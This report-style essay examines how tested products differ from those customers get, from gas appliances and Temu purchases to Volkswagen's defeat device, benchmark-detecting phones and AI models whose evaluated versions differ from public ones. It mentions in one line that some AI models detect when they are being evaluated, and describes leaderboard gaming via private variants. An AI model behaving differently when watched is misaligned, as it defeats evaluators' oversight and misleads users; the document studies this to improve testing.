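In a more recent campaign, authorities bought 74 gas barbecues, camping stoves and cookers in shops and online in 13 countries. DIY International's *Barbecues, camping stoves, gas cookers* (2026) reports that 54 of them (73 percent) failed. Of these, 23 lacked documents or labels and 31 had performance faults, most often related to safety at high temperatures. The authorities had finished assessing 48 of the failures, and rated 37 as low risk and five as high or serious. The article describes the appliances as "selected", so the 73 percent can't be used as an estimate for all gas appliances either.

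A random sample would give such an estimate, but it would find fewer bad products for the same money. In the example above, 175 randomly chosen models would include about 26 bad ones, compared with 90 in the targeted sample. An authority that wants to protect customers this year will understandably prefer the targeted sample.

The EU could afford to test an occasional random sample. With 200 randomly chosen models, the estimated failure rate would usually be within about 5 percentage points of the true one. This would be a single figure for the whole market, because 200 models are too few to judge each product group separately. The Commission puts the typical price of a laboratory test at €1,000 to €10,000, so testing one unit of each model would cost between €200,000 and €2 million. The EU spent more than €20 million on supporting market surveillance and related work on the energy rules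 between 2017 and 2024.

### Test purchases from Temu and Shein

Consumer organizations have used anonymous purchases to check whether cheap goods from online platforms are safe. In 2025, Stiftung Warentest and partner organizations from Belgium and Denmark bought 162 products from sellers on Temu and Shein. According to the German broadcaster DW, 110 of them fell short of EU standards and around a quarter were potentially dangerous. Belga News Agency's *70 per cent of Shein and Temu products violate safety standards* puts the number that fell short at 112, citing the Belgian partner, Testachats.

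Failure rates differed greatly by type of product. The testers bought 54 each of necklaces, USB chargers and toys for small children. Jungfer (2025) reports in *A lot of poison for little money* that 5 necklaces and 52 chargers failed, and Belga's figures imply that 53 toys did. The overall failure rate of 68 percent therefore depends heavily on what the organizations chose to buy. Necklaces alone would have given a rate of 9 percent, and chargers alone 96 percent.

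Some faults were serious. One necklace from Shein contained 8,500 times the limit for cadmium, which can cause cancer. Ten of the 27 chargers from Shein exceeded the 77°C limit, reaching up to 88°C. Toys from Temu had small parts that could come loose and choke a child. All the toys carried the CE mark, which proves little when nobody checks the maker's declaration.

The testers also used their anonymity to see how the platforms handled complaints. When Stiftung Warentest identified itself and reported the faults, the platforms promised to remove the products. In some cases the testers complained as ordinary customers instead and, according to Jungfer, got only empty phrases and references to the usual return options. A tester that always gave its name would have got a much better impression of the platforms' customer service.

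A smaller test in 2026 had a similar result. Consumer organizations led by the French group Que Choisir Ensemble ordered 14 no-name sunscreens from platforms such as Temu, Shein and AliExpress. The Austrian consumer association VKI (2026) could not recommend any of them, because the tests found seriously inadequate UV protection and banned or questionable ingredients.

### Bavaria's test purchases

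An authority took part directly in a Bavarian project in 2025. ibi research's *Gefährliche Schnäppchen* (2025) ("Dangerous bargains") reports that people posing as ordinary customers ordered 182 items from Temu, Shein, AliExpress, Banggood and TikTok Shop. They used the same shopping lists on every platform, focusing on toys and other children's products. The platforms or their sellers canceled the orders for 11 items.

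Bavaria's market surveillance authority then examined 28 of the products, including power strips, safety vests, sunglasses and stuffed animals with button eyes. Half failed the technical tests, and all but one failed the check for required information, such as the maker's details or an instruction manual. None passed both. The authority judged that eight posed a serious risk and reported them to Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous products.

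The Bavarian retail association, whose members compete with these platforms, helped fund the project. This is a reason for caution about the choice of products, though a public authority did the safety tests. ibi research suggests that the number of dangerous items among all 182 was probably much higher than eight. That is plausible, since most of them were never sent to a laboratory, but the 29 percent rate among the 28 can't be applied to the rest, which included lower-risk products such as birthday cards.

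The project also had practical difficulties with buying anonymously online. AliExpress blocked several of the buyers' accounts after the purchases without giving a reason, and Banggood canceled nine of the 15 items ordered there. Officials who searched only for the legal product category would also have missed some products. At the time, Temu and Shein listed sunglasses without the word "sun", and Temu had no pacifier chains under that name but sold similar items as key rings.

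### The cost of testing

Buying a product often costs less than testing it. The 74 gas appliances cost an average of €170 each, or about €12,600 in total, while a laboratory test of one energy-related model typically costs several times that average. Large or complex products can cost more than €10,000 to test. If a product appears to fail, the authority must then obtain and test three more units.

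As a result, authorities perform few laboratory tests. Germany inspected 73,000 products under the energy label rules in 2024 and Ireland 24,000, but most inspections across the EU were document checks in shops and online. EU authorities have carried out 3,147 in-depth inspections since 2017, or about 350 a year, while some two million models are registered. In 2025, the Commission started legal proceedings against Portugal and Romania because neither had reported any in-depth inspections for 2023.

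The auditors found that the amount of testing varied widely between the countries they visited. Sweden tested around 70 products a year in its own laboratory. In France, the energy label authority tested fewer than 10 a year, and the ecodesign authority tested none. These figures are from before 2020, but they show how much a product's chance of being tested could depend on where it was sold.

More testing would probably pay for itself. The auditors cite a Nordic study, based on data from 2011 to 2013, which estimated that each euro spent on market surveillance saved €13 through better energy efficiency. But the savings go to people who pay electricity bills, and the cost comes out of the authority's budget. Reclaiming costs from companies helps only when the product fails and the company can be made to pay.

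Authorities could also save money by using one another's results. The auditors found that this was difficult because makers often used different model numbers in different countries, and the shared database didn't show which ones were equivalent. Polish officials might therefore pay to test a television that Swedish officials had already tested under another model number. Joint campaigns avoid some of this duplication. EEPLIANT4, the successor to EEPLIANT3, planned laboratory tests of around 100 cooking appliances and 35 vacuum cleaners for 2026.

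### Sellers outside the EU

A failed test has less effect when the seller is outside the EU. An authority can order a company in Germany to withdraw a charger and fine it if it refuses. It has much less power over a small seller in China that ships directly to customers, and it may have no one to bill for the test. In the Bavarian project, more than two thirds of the tested products lacked the required details of a representative in the EU, who is often the only person the authority can reach.

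The platform is easier to reach, but its duties are limited. BEUC, which represents European consumer organizations, says in its *Joint letter to EVP Stéphane Séjourné on the European Product Act* that current law treats platforms as mere intermediaries, so authorities largely depend on reporting products one at a time. Under Article 14, authorities can demand that a platform remove a listing only if the product poses a serious risk and no other effective means are available. A lamp that uses more electricity than the figure on its label is unlikely to qualify. The Commission reports that bigger platforms often remove products voluntarily, but that their wide product ranges have added to the authorities' work.

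A seller whose listing is removed may offer the same charger under a new name the next day, and an official would have to buy and test it again to prove that it was the same. If the listing disappears before the authority has confirmed a suspected failure, the authority may not be able to get three more units. The seller can also ship a different charger under an existing listing, as SSD makers did when they changed components without changing the product name.

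Customs officers could stop some of these products at the border, but about 12 million small parcels from online shops enter the EU every day. The Commission says customs checks on products under the energy rules have remained limited and have found few violations.

The European Commission scheduled a European Product Act for the third quarter of 2026 to revise the rules. The EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, lists unsafe products ordered online from outside the EU among the reasons for the act. BEUC and the other signatories of its letter want the new law to treat platforms as economic operators, the legal term for companies, such as makers and importers, that are responsible for a product. An authority that bought a dangerous toy on Temu could then hold Temu to account, even if the authority never found the seller.

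## Products that recognize a test

In *test recognition*, a product detects a test and performs differently. Cars and phones have done this, and some AI models also detect when they are being evaluated. Anonymous purchase does not prevent it, because the test procedure triggers the behavior. An official who buys a washing machine under a false name gets the same software as every other customer, including any software that makes the machine do better in a laboratory. A tester who follows the standard procedure will therefore get the same flattering result from a retail sample as from a review unit.

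### The Volkswagen diesels

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the US with software that detected an emissions test and turned the exhaust controls fully on only during the test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars met the standard in the laboratory but in normal driving emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog.

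The official test was easy to recognize because the car stood on rollers while a driver followed a fixed sequence of speeds without needing to steer. In its September 2015 notice of violation, the agency listed the inputs the software used, including steering wheel position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure.

The study that exposed the cars was meant to show European lawmakers that diesels could be clean. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected cars built for the strict US limits to prove it, and in 2013 it hired a team at West Virginia University (WVU) for $70,000. WVU Magazine's *Double Exposure* (2016) recounts that the team planned to drive between West Virginia and Florida but couldn't find suitable diesels to rent. It found three cars around Los Angeles instead, a Volkswagen Jetta and a BMW X5 from two rental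 agencies and a Volkswagen Passat from a private owner. The team did not buy the cars, but the manufacturers had no part in choosing them.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiment. After checking the cars and finding no fault codes, the team installed portable equipment to analyze the exhaust during the drive. Each car covered five routes, including highways, three city centers and a mountain road that climbed about 1,000 meters. The two Volkswagens also took the standard laboratory test at the California regulator's facility. The NOx limit was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometer.

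| Car | Laboratory result (g/km) | Emissions on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 0.022 | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Passat | 0.016 | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | Within the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain route |

The same two Volkswagens passed easily in the laboratory and failed badly on the road. Ordinary differences between the tests couldn't explain such a gap. On the road, the equipment and people on board made the cars about 10 percent heavier than the weight used in the laboratory test. The Jetta emitted up to 90 percent more NOx while it was cleaning its particle filter, but that is less than double. Only the laboratory test included a cold start, which usually raises emissions, so that difference should have made the road results look better.

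The BMW's results showed that a diesel could meet the limit in much everyday driving. The comparison was imperfect because the BMW drove through downtown Los Angeles on a public holiday, averaging 38 km/h, while the Volkswagens had averaged 24 km/h in weekday traffic.

The team also drove the Passat for almost 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on flat stretches with the cruise control set to about 120 km/h, so a short road test could have missed the excess emissions.

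Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, left out the names of the cars, and limited their conclusions to the three they tested. Regulators then investigated. According to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the WVU team, Volkswagen engineers admitted the use of a defeat device (the legal term for such software) to California's regulator on September 3, 2015, more than two years after the road tests.

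If the team had bought both Volkswagens anonymously but run only the official test, both cars would have passed. Carder compared the official procedure to giving a student all the questions before an exam. In the late 1990s, regulators had already found that six makers of truck engines used software that saved fuel on the road but raised NOx emissions above the laboratory level. The makers called it a misunderstanding and settled for $1 billion. The US then introduced road checks for trucks, but not for passenger cars.

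### Phones and benchmark apps

A phone can recognize a test even more easily, by the name of the benchmark app used to measure its speed. In July 2013, AnandTech found that one version of Samsung's Galaxy S4 let its graphics processor run at 533 MHz in certain benchmark apps but at no more than 480 MHz in games. The phone's software contained the word "BenchmarkBooster".

Samsung replied that 533 MHz was the normal maximum and that its browser, camera and video player could also run at that speed. It said the phone lowered the limit for some games to prevent overload during long sessions. Even if this was true, the benchmarks overstated the speed available to those games, which many readers wanted the scores to predict.

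Later that year, the technology site Ars Technica tested Samsung's Galaxy Note 3 with Geekbench, a popular benchmark, and with a copy that ran the same calculations under a different name. The original scored about 20 percent higher on the same phone, and the name was the only plausible cause.

UL, which publishes the 3DMark benchmark, used a similar method in 2018. It ran a private version of the app on several Huawei phones and found that the public version scored up to 47 percent higher. UL removed the phones from its rankings. Huawei said that its software adjusted performance to the task and promised to let customers turn on the faster mode. Reviewers would still have to say which mode produced a score.

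### Detection, optimization and changed settings

A product can also do better in a test than at home without detecting the test. A manufacturer that knows the official test uses a full load can legally build a washing machine that is most efficient with full loads. A television may use little power as delivered, but much more after its owner chooses a brighter picture. Their test results mislead buyers only to the extent that the test differs from ordinary use.

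With televisions, it can be hard to tell test detection from optimization. Laboratories measure a set's power while it plays a standard ten-minute clip that cuts to a new scene every few seconds. One model dimmed its backlight, which reduced its power from about 95 watts to 85 over the first 100 seconds. Oeko-Institut's *Closing all roads to circumvention of EU ecodesign and energy labelling legislation* (2021) describes the dispute without naming the maker. The maker said the function responded to any fast-moving content, such as sports. The test laboratory said that pictures as fast as those in the clip never appeared in real broadcasts.

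The researchers couldn't prove either claim. The maker declared 110 watts, well above the measured figure, so it hadn't used the dimming to improve its label. It said the margin allowed for differences between units.

Samsung faced a similar suspicion in 2015, after The Guardian reported on laboratory tests of one of its televisions. The company answered that its "motion lighting" was on by default and worked both at home and in the laboratory. A tester could check this by playing several hours of ordinary programs and recording when the set dims. If it dims during football matches, it isn't reacting only to the test clip. The label would still exaggerate the savings for someone who mostly watches slower programs.

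In a separate US dispute, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, reported in 2016 that some Samsung, LG and Vizio televisions turned off energy-saving features when the owner changed the picture mode. The group accepted that this might be legal but considered it bad faith. A test with the factory settings would be accurate only for customers who did not change them.

### What ANTICSS found in household appliances

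The Volkswagen case prompted the EU to fund ANTICSS, a project that looked for similar manipulation in household appliances from 2018 to 2021. Oeko-Institut, a German research institute, coordinated it. The project collected 39 suspicious cases from authorities, laboratories and others, examined 18 in detail and tested 24 models. It classified one model as circumvention, meaning the maker had arranged a better result specifically for the test. It called five borderline, because the favorable behavior could also occur at home, if only rarely. The project chose suspicious models, so 6 out of 24 is a poor guide to how common such behavior is in appliances in general.

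None of the six proved to contain software like Volkswagen's. The clearest case was a dishwasher with a declared capacity of 16 place settings. Instructions written only for test laboratories told them to remove the third rack and split the cutlery basket. Set up as a customer would receive it, the machine held 12 place settings and used 29 percent more energy and 34 percent more water for each.

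The borderline cases relied on gaps in the test procedures:

- A 10 kg washing machine used 0.55 kWh for a half load and 0.81 kWh for a full load, the two amounts in the standard test. With 6 kg, it used 0.95 kWh, more than with 10.
- The manual of one oven included a yogurt recipe that required removing the shelf guides. The laboratory therefore had to measure the oven without them, which raised its volume from 62 to 71 liters. The project found a second oven with the same problem.
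- Another oven let its temperature drop from 190°C to 89°C during the energy measurement. It heated up again before the laboratory measured the temperature.
- A refrigerator's display turned off only if nobody opened the door for 24 hours. The standard test involved no door openings, so it missed about 17 kWh a year and put the model one efficiency class too high.

The washing machine is the most suspicious of these. It may run efficiently near those two loads, which would help some customers, or it may have a sensor that recognizes the exact test loads. The project didn't establish which.

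ANTICSS estimated that such behavior could waste between 395 and 5,982 terajoules of primary energy a year across the EU. The upper figure assumes that every product with the same technical feature behaves like the suspicious ones. In both estimates, at least half of the loss comes from televisions that dim their backlights, although the project had not shown that this was circumvention. The figures are therefore weak evidence of the size of the problem.

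### What the EU bans

Since 2019, new EU ecodesign regulations have banned products that can detect a test and automatically change their performance to get a better result. A typical example, the article on *Circumvention and software updates* in the rules for televisions and other displays, also forbids updates that increase a product's energy use unless the owner agrees beforehand. Without this rule, a maker could sell an efficient television, then use an update to make it brighter and less efficient after the authorities had tested it.

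This ban would cover a television with software like Volkswagen's, but not the dishwasher, because a laboratory worker changed it by hand. ANTICSS recommended a wider ban. In Article 40 of its newer ecodesign law, the European Union (2024) also prohibits instructions that alter a product specifically for testing, and products designed to get worse shortly after the customer starts using them.

The wider ban applies to a type of product only once the European Commission has adopted detailed rules for it under the new law. The ban would clearly cover the dishwasher's instructions. It might also cover the yogurt recipe, because the law treats any instruction to alter a product by hand before a test as specific to testing if the change affects performance. The refrigerator's display would probably remain legal, since it works the same way in a laboratory and in an empty house, so opening the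 door during the test would be a better remedy.

### Changing the test

Running a standard test exactly as written can't reveal whether a product recognizes it. The tester has to change something that shouldn't matter much and see whether the result changes more than it should. ANTICSS altered only the suspicious part of each procedure, such as the load in the washing machine. It treated differences in results as significant if they exceeded the authorities' verification tolerance.

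The changes should be hard to predict. A maker can tune a washing machine for two known loads, but if the tester may choose any load, the maker must make it efficient with all of them. A laboratory in the project developed a tool that selects random conditions for testing refrigerators. In a September 2015 letter reprinted by The Auto Channel (2015), the EPA likewise told carmakers that it would add evaluations designed to find defeat devices.

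Varying the test makes results harder to repeat and compare. ANTICSS did not establish that its modified tests gave repeatable results, so some of the differences it found could come from the new method. Comparing two washing machines is also unfair if one gets a 6 kg load and the other gets 8 kg. A tester can avoid this by drawing the conditions at random after buying the machines, then using the same conditions for every model. Results from different years would still be hard to compare, so the standard test remains useful for rankings, with the varied one as a check.

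Tests in real use are less precise than laboratory tests. In three laboratory runs, the Passat's emissions averaged 0.016 g/km, with a standard deviation of 0.002. On the long highway drive, they averaged 0.26 g/km, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Traffic alone can change the driving conditions on a route. On the Los Angeles highway route, the Jetta averaged 78 km/h around midday and 42 km/h during the evening rush. A road test can expose a car that emits 15 times the limit, but it is a poor way to rank two cars that differ by 10 percent. The portable equipment also cost about $250,000.

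Disguising a benchmark app barely affects repeatability, because the calculations stay the same. But a phone maker can add the new name to the list of apps its phones recognize once it learns that name, or write software that recognizes the calculations instead. UL kept its disguised version private for this reason, so outsiders couldn't repeat its test.

Experts consulted by Oeko-Institut disagreed about whether authorities could legally use a modified test to prove circumvention. Some believed that an authority could use one only to question the maker, because no official standard contained it. Others thought that any lawful evidence could prove circumvention and that a court should decide whether it was convincing. ANTICSS recommended adding modified tests to the official standards, which would settle the question. Makers could then prepare for those tests too, unless the standards required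 some test conditions to be chosen at random.

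## How an evaluated AI model can differ from the one the public uses

A phone that detects a benchmark app is still the phone that customers buy. People who evaluate AI models often can't be sure they are testing the model the public uses, because it runs on the developer's computers and they see only its answers. The version they test may differ from the public one because the developer deliberately substituted another, kept developing the model or made a mistake.

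### What makes up a "unit" of an AI model

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Training produces a model's *weights*, billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. Copies of the weights are identical, so customers don't face the luck of the draw that buyers of graphics cards do. But customers rarely use the weights alone. The service they pay for also includes:

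- a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the customer's request
- a reasoning budget, which limits how much the model may write to work out an answer, or how many attempts it may make
- tools, such as web search, and a harness, the program that runs the tools and controls what the model remembers from one step to the next
- safety filters, which block some requests or send them to another model
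- serving software, which spreads requests over many computers and may round the weights to make them cheaper to run.

A safety filter can switch a customer to a model with different weights, which can change the answers. When Anthropic's filter flags a request to its Fable 5 model as sensitive, the system may pass it to the weaker Opus 4.8 and notify the user, according to *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. Someone who tested Fable 5 on dangerous subjects would therefore partly be testing Opus 4.8. The article also says that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, allows models with rounded weights unless the customer opts out. These versions cost less but may give worse answers to some prompts.

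The harness alone can change a score substantially. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness adapted to OpenAI's service, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The second run also cost less, $19,000 instead of $26,000.

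OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that two settings raised the model's score on the benchmark's public tasks from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI pointed out that it uses both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize's figure is more useful for comparing models under equal conditions, while OpenAI's is more useful for predicting how the model will do in OpenAI's own products. A customer whose own program uses the model without the two settings will probably get something closer to the lower score.

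### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

In April 2025, Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 Maverick model. In the launch announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version". LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena, and now Arena) is a website where visitors enter a prompt, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

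An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 ranked second on LMArena, but Meta had released a different version. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The gap was smaller than the ranks suggest, because many models' scores differed only slightly.

Part of the difference was style. The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When LMArena's ranking is adjusted for length and formatting, the experimental version falls from second place to fifth. That is still far above 32nd, so either the adjustment is incomplete or Meta had changed more than the style.

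LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and promised to update its rules. Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel responded that "we experiment with all types of custom variants", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. According to the same report, Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules.

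Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, said users saw uneven quality because some services had not yet set up the new models properly. He also denied that Meta had trained the models on test questions. Faulty setups may explain some early complaints, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, soon attributed the difference in rank to tuning. In *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview with Patel, he said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could rank near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning.

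Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, was harsher. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and reports his claim that the team used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun says he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have seen this himself. But Meta's own announcement shows that the substitution was deliberate. Customers could not get the tested version at all, so the case is closer to Pontiac's GTO with the larger engine than to a golden sample. Meta did disclose that the version was experimental, though many readers probably noticed only the rank.

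### Choosing the best of many variants

Meta had also tested many other versions on LMArena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site in early 2025 and traced the anonymous models to their developers. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. A separate leaderboard for models that handle images had 16 more from Meta.

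A developer could privately test several variants on LMArena and release the one with the highest score. LMArena published only the released model's score. This is the same kind of selection as when a manufacturer measures ten units and sends the reviewer the best one. Because only a limited number of people vote on each variant, part of the winner's lead is luck, as with Lensrentals' best lenses.

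Suppose a developer tests 27 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the limited number of votes adds a random error of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 36 points above the variants' mean. About 25 of those points reflect a better model, and the other 11 are luck.

The effect of luck disappears as new votes come in, but the 25 points remain. If the developer releases the winning variant, every customer benefits, because weights can be copied, whereas a graphics card maker can't copy its best chip. The ranking may still be unfair to a rival that tested only one variant. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one this way. The variant that LMArena's voters like best also isn't necessarily the best at programming, for example.

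The researchers tried the method by submitting two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena objected in *Our response* that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer that can choose which score to publish can still benefit from noise.

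The size of the benefit is harder to establish. In the paper's simulation, testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points according to one passage, but another passage gives about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena replied that these numbers depend on how much variation the researchers assumed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as people cast new votes. That estimate is plausible if the gain comes only from luck. With 3,000 votes at even odds, the random error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. But the estimate leaves out any gain from real differences between variants, which LMArena regards as a benefit of testing.

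LMArena also denied favoring large companies, saying any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. It noted it had tested nine unreleased models since January for Cohere, the AI company where many of the paper's authors work. The paper acknowledges that Cohere competes on the leaderboard and had submitted private variants for the study.

LMArena promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes after release, if its developer had privately tested more than 10 models in parallel. This would remove most of the luck but leave the losing variants' scores hidden, which Willison considered the more important problem. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every variant's score and limit how many each developer could test at once, for example to three.

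### OpenAI's o3 before and after release

An evaluator may also test an early version that customers will never get, much as reviewers sometimes receive preproduction hardware. OpenAI previewed its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. ARC Prize tested both versions on 100 partly secret puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an older benchmark. The table combines results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

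| Version | Computing budget | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Preview | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| Released | Medium reasoning setting | 53% |
| Released | Low reasoning setting | 41% |

A sample is one run of the model on a puzzle. Using 1,024 samples instead of 6 took about 172 times as much computing and raised the preview's score by 12 points. ARC Prize could have paid a person about $5 to solve a puzzle. By its current estimate, the model's cost per puzzle rose from $26 to $4,560. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives earlier estimates of $200 and $20,000.

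At the medium setting, the released o3 returned no answer to 7 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted these as wrong. Even if it had solved all seven, it would have scored only 60 percent. At the high setting, it answered 37 puzzles and got 82 percent of them right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because too many answers were missing. The model tended to finish the easier puzzles first, so the 82 percent probably overstates its ability.

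OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview and that customers could not get the preview's computing budget. The company had trained the preview on 75 percent of the benchmark's public training puzzles but had not directly trained the released model on them. It had also tuned the released model for chat and other products. ARC Prize did not test these changes separately, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop came from the smaller budget.

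OpenAI said in December that o3 had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, tested the released version and got about 10 percent. OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, but the higher figure received more attention.

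Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more computing. OpenAI may also have used an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch's set had 290. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had since made the model cheaper to run and more useful in general. Scores from 2025 are also hard to compare with current ones because Epoch found errors in 42 percent of the problems and corrected or removed the faulty ones in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

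Most of this looks like ordinary development. OpenAI presented o3 as a preview, and ARC Prize published the number of samples and the estimated cost with the scores. But customers who remembered only the headline scores expected a model they could not buy.

In September 2026, OpenAI changed several scores in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra after publishing it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that the older GPT-5.6 Sol's result on a cybersecurity test had risen from 5.5 to 11.5 percent. OpenAI then said that the higher figure came from a reasoning level it didn't sell for Sol, and that it was looking into restoring the lower figure. Astra's reported hallucination rate, which is how often the model makes things up, went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back.

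OpenAI described the changes as fixes meant to give its best estimate of "available model performance". Not all of them favored OpenAI, and two of Anthropic's models gained on a health test. OpenAI also warned in the announcement that its scores were the highest at any reasoning level, so a customer who chose a cheaper level should have expected lower performance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes but thought developers should explain what they had changed about a test when they revised a score.

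### Models that change after release

Even if the evaluator and the customer get the same model at first, the developer can change it later. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the paper's first edition, GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, and the share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent.

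Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected to the scoring. Every number in the test was prime, so a model's score was just the percentage of times it answered yes. They argued that GPT-4 had mostly changed its default guess, not lost a skill. The June version also put formatting marks around its code, which the coding test counted as a failure even if the code was correct. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added numbers that weren't prime and still found that accuracy fell from 84 to 51 percent, about what guessing would achieve.

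The study showed that GPT-4's behavior had changed, but it was weaker evidence that the model had become less capable. The change in formatting could still break a customer's program that expected bare code. Comparing two fixed versions also reveals little about what happens in between. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a project that addressed this by recording ChatGPT's answers to benchmark questions monthly and daily.

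Releasing new versions is ordinary development, but a developer can also substitute one model for another. In September 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek announced that from September 14 it would send every request for its V4 Pro model to the smaller V4.1 Flash, according to The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026). A customer's program could still request V4 Pro by name but would get a different model.

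Unlike the SSD makers that changed parts without telling anyone, DeepSeek announced the switch and charged the lower Flash price. It said Flash was faster and did better in DeepSeek's own tests. But customers had only about four days to check whether this held for their own tasks, and they couldn't stay with V4 Pro if it didn't. Earlier evaluations of V4 Pro would no longer describe the model customers got under that name.

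Anthropic's Claude models got worse by accident in August and early September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three faults. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that such faults are harder to avoid because Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms.

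The effects depended on the model and the date. According to the company's notice in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), one fault affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 and became more common from August 29 until Anthropic fixed it on September 4. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. By Anthropic's account, the routing fault reached 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. If the model normally answered 80 percent of an evaluator's questions correctly, and the fault halved its accuracy on the questions it affected, the score in that hour would have fallen to about 74 percent.

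Some users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately lowering quality to save money. In a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic*, the company denied ever doing this because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders couldn't check the denial directly, because a bug and a deliberate saving can produce the same bad answers. The detailed account of the faults makes Anthropic's explanation credible, though the company admitted taking too long to notice them. An evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 in July would have measured a better service than some customers got at the end of August, even though Anthropic had not intended to change the model.

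## What evaluation through ordinary public API access can establish

Consumer Reports buys cars at the normal price and tests them. An outside evaluator can do roughly the same with an AI model through *public API access*, meaning paid use of the model through the programming interface (API) open to any customer on standard terms. This keeps the developer from choosing a special version for the test. But the model stays on the developer's computers, so partway through the test the developer could still change it, or treat the evaluator differently after recognizing them.

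### Buying access and running the test

The evaluator first opens an account with the model's developer or an authorized seller. Unofficial resellers are cheaper and work in countries that the developer doesn't serve, but they may not deliver the model they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, traced 17 such resellers through the code behind 187 research papers. They tested 24 combinations of model and reseller, covering three of the resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 percent of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37 percent through the resellers.

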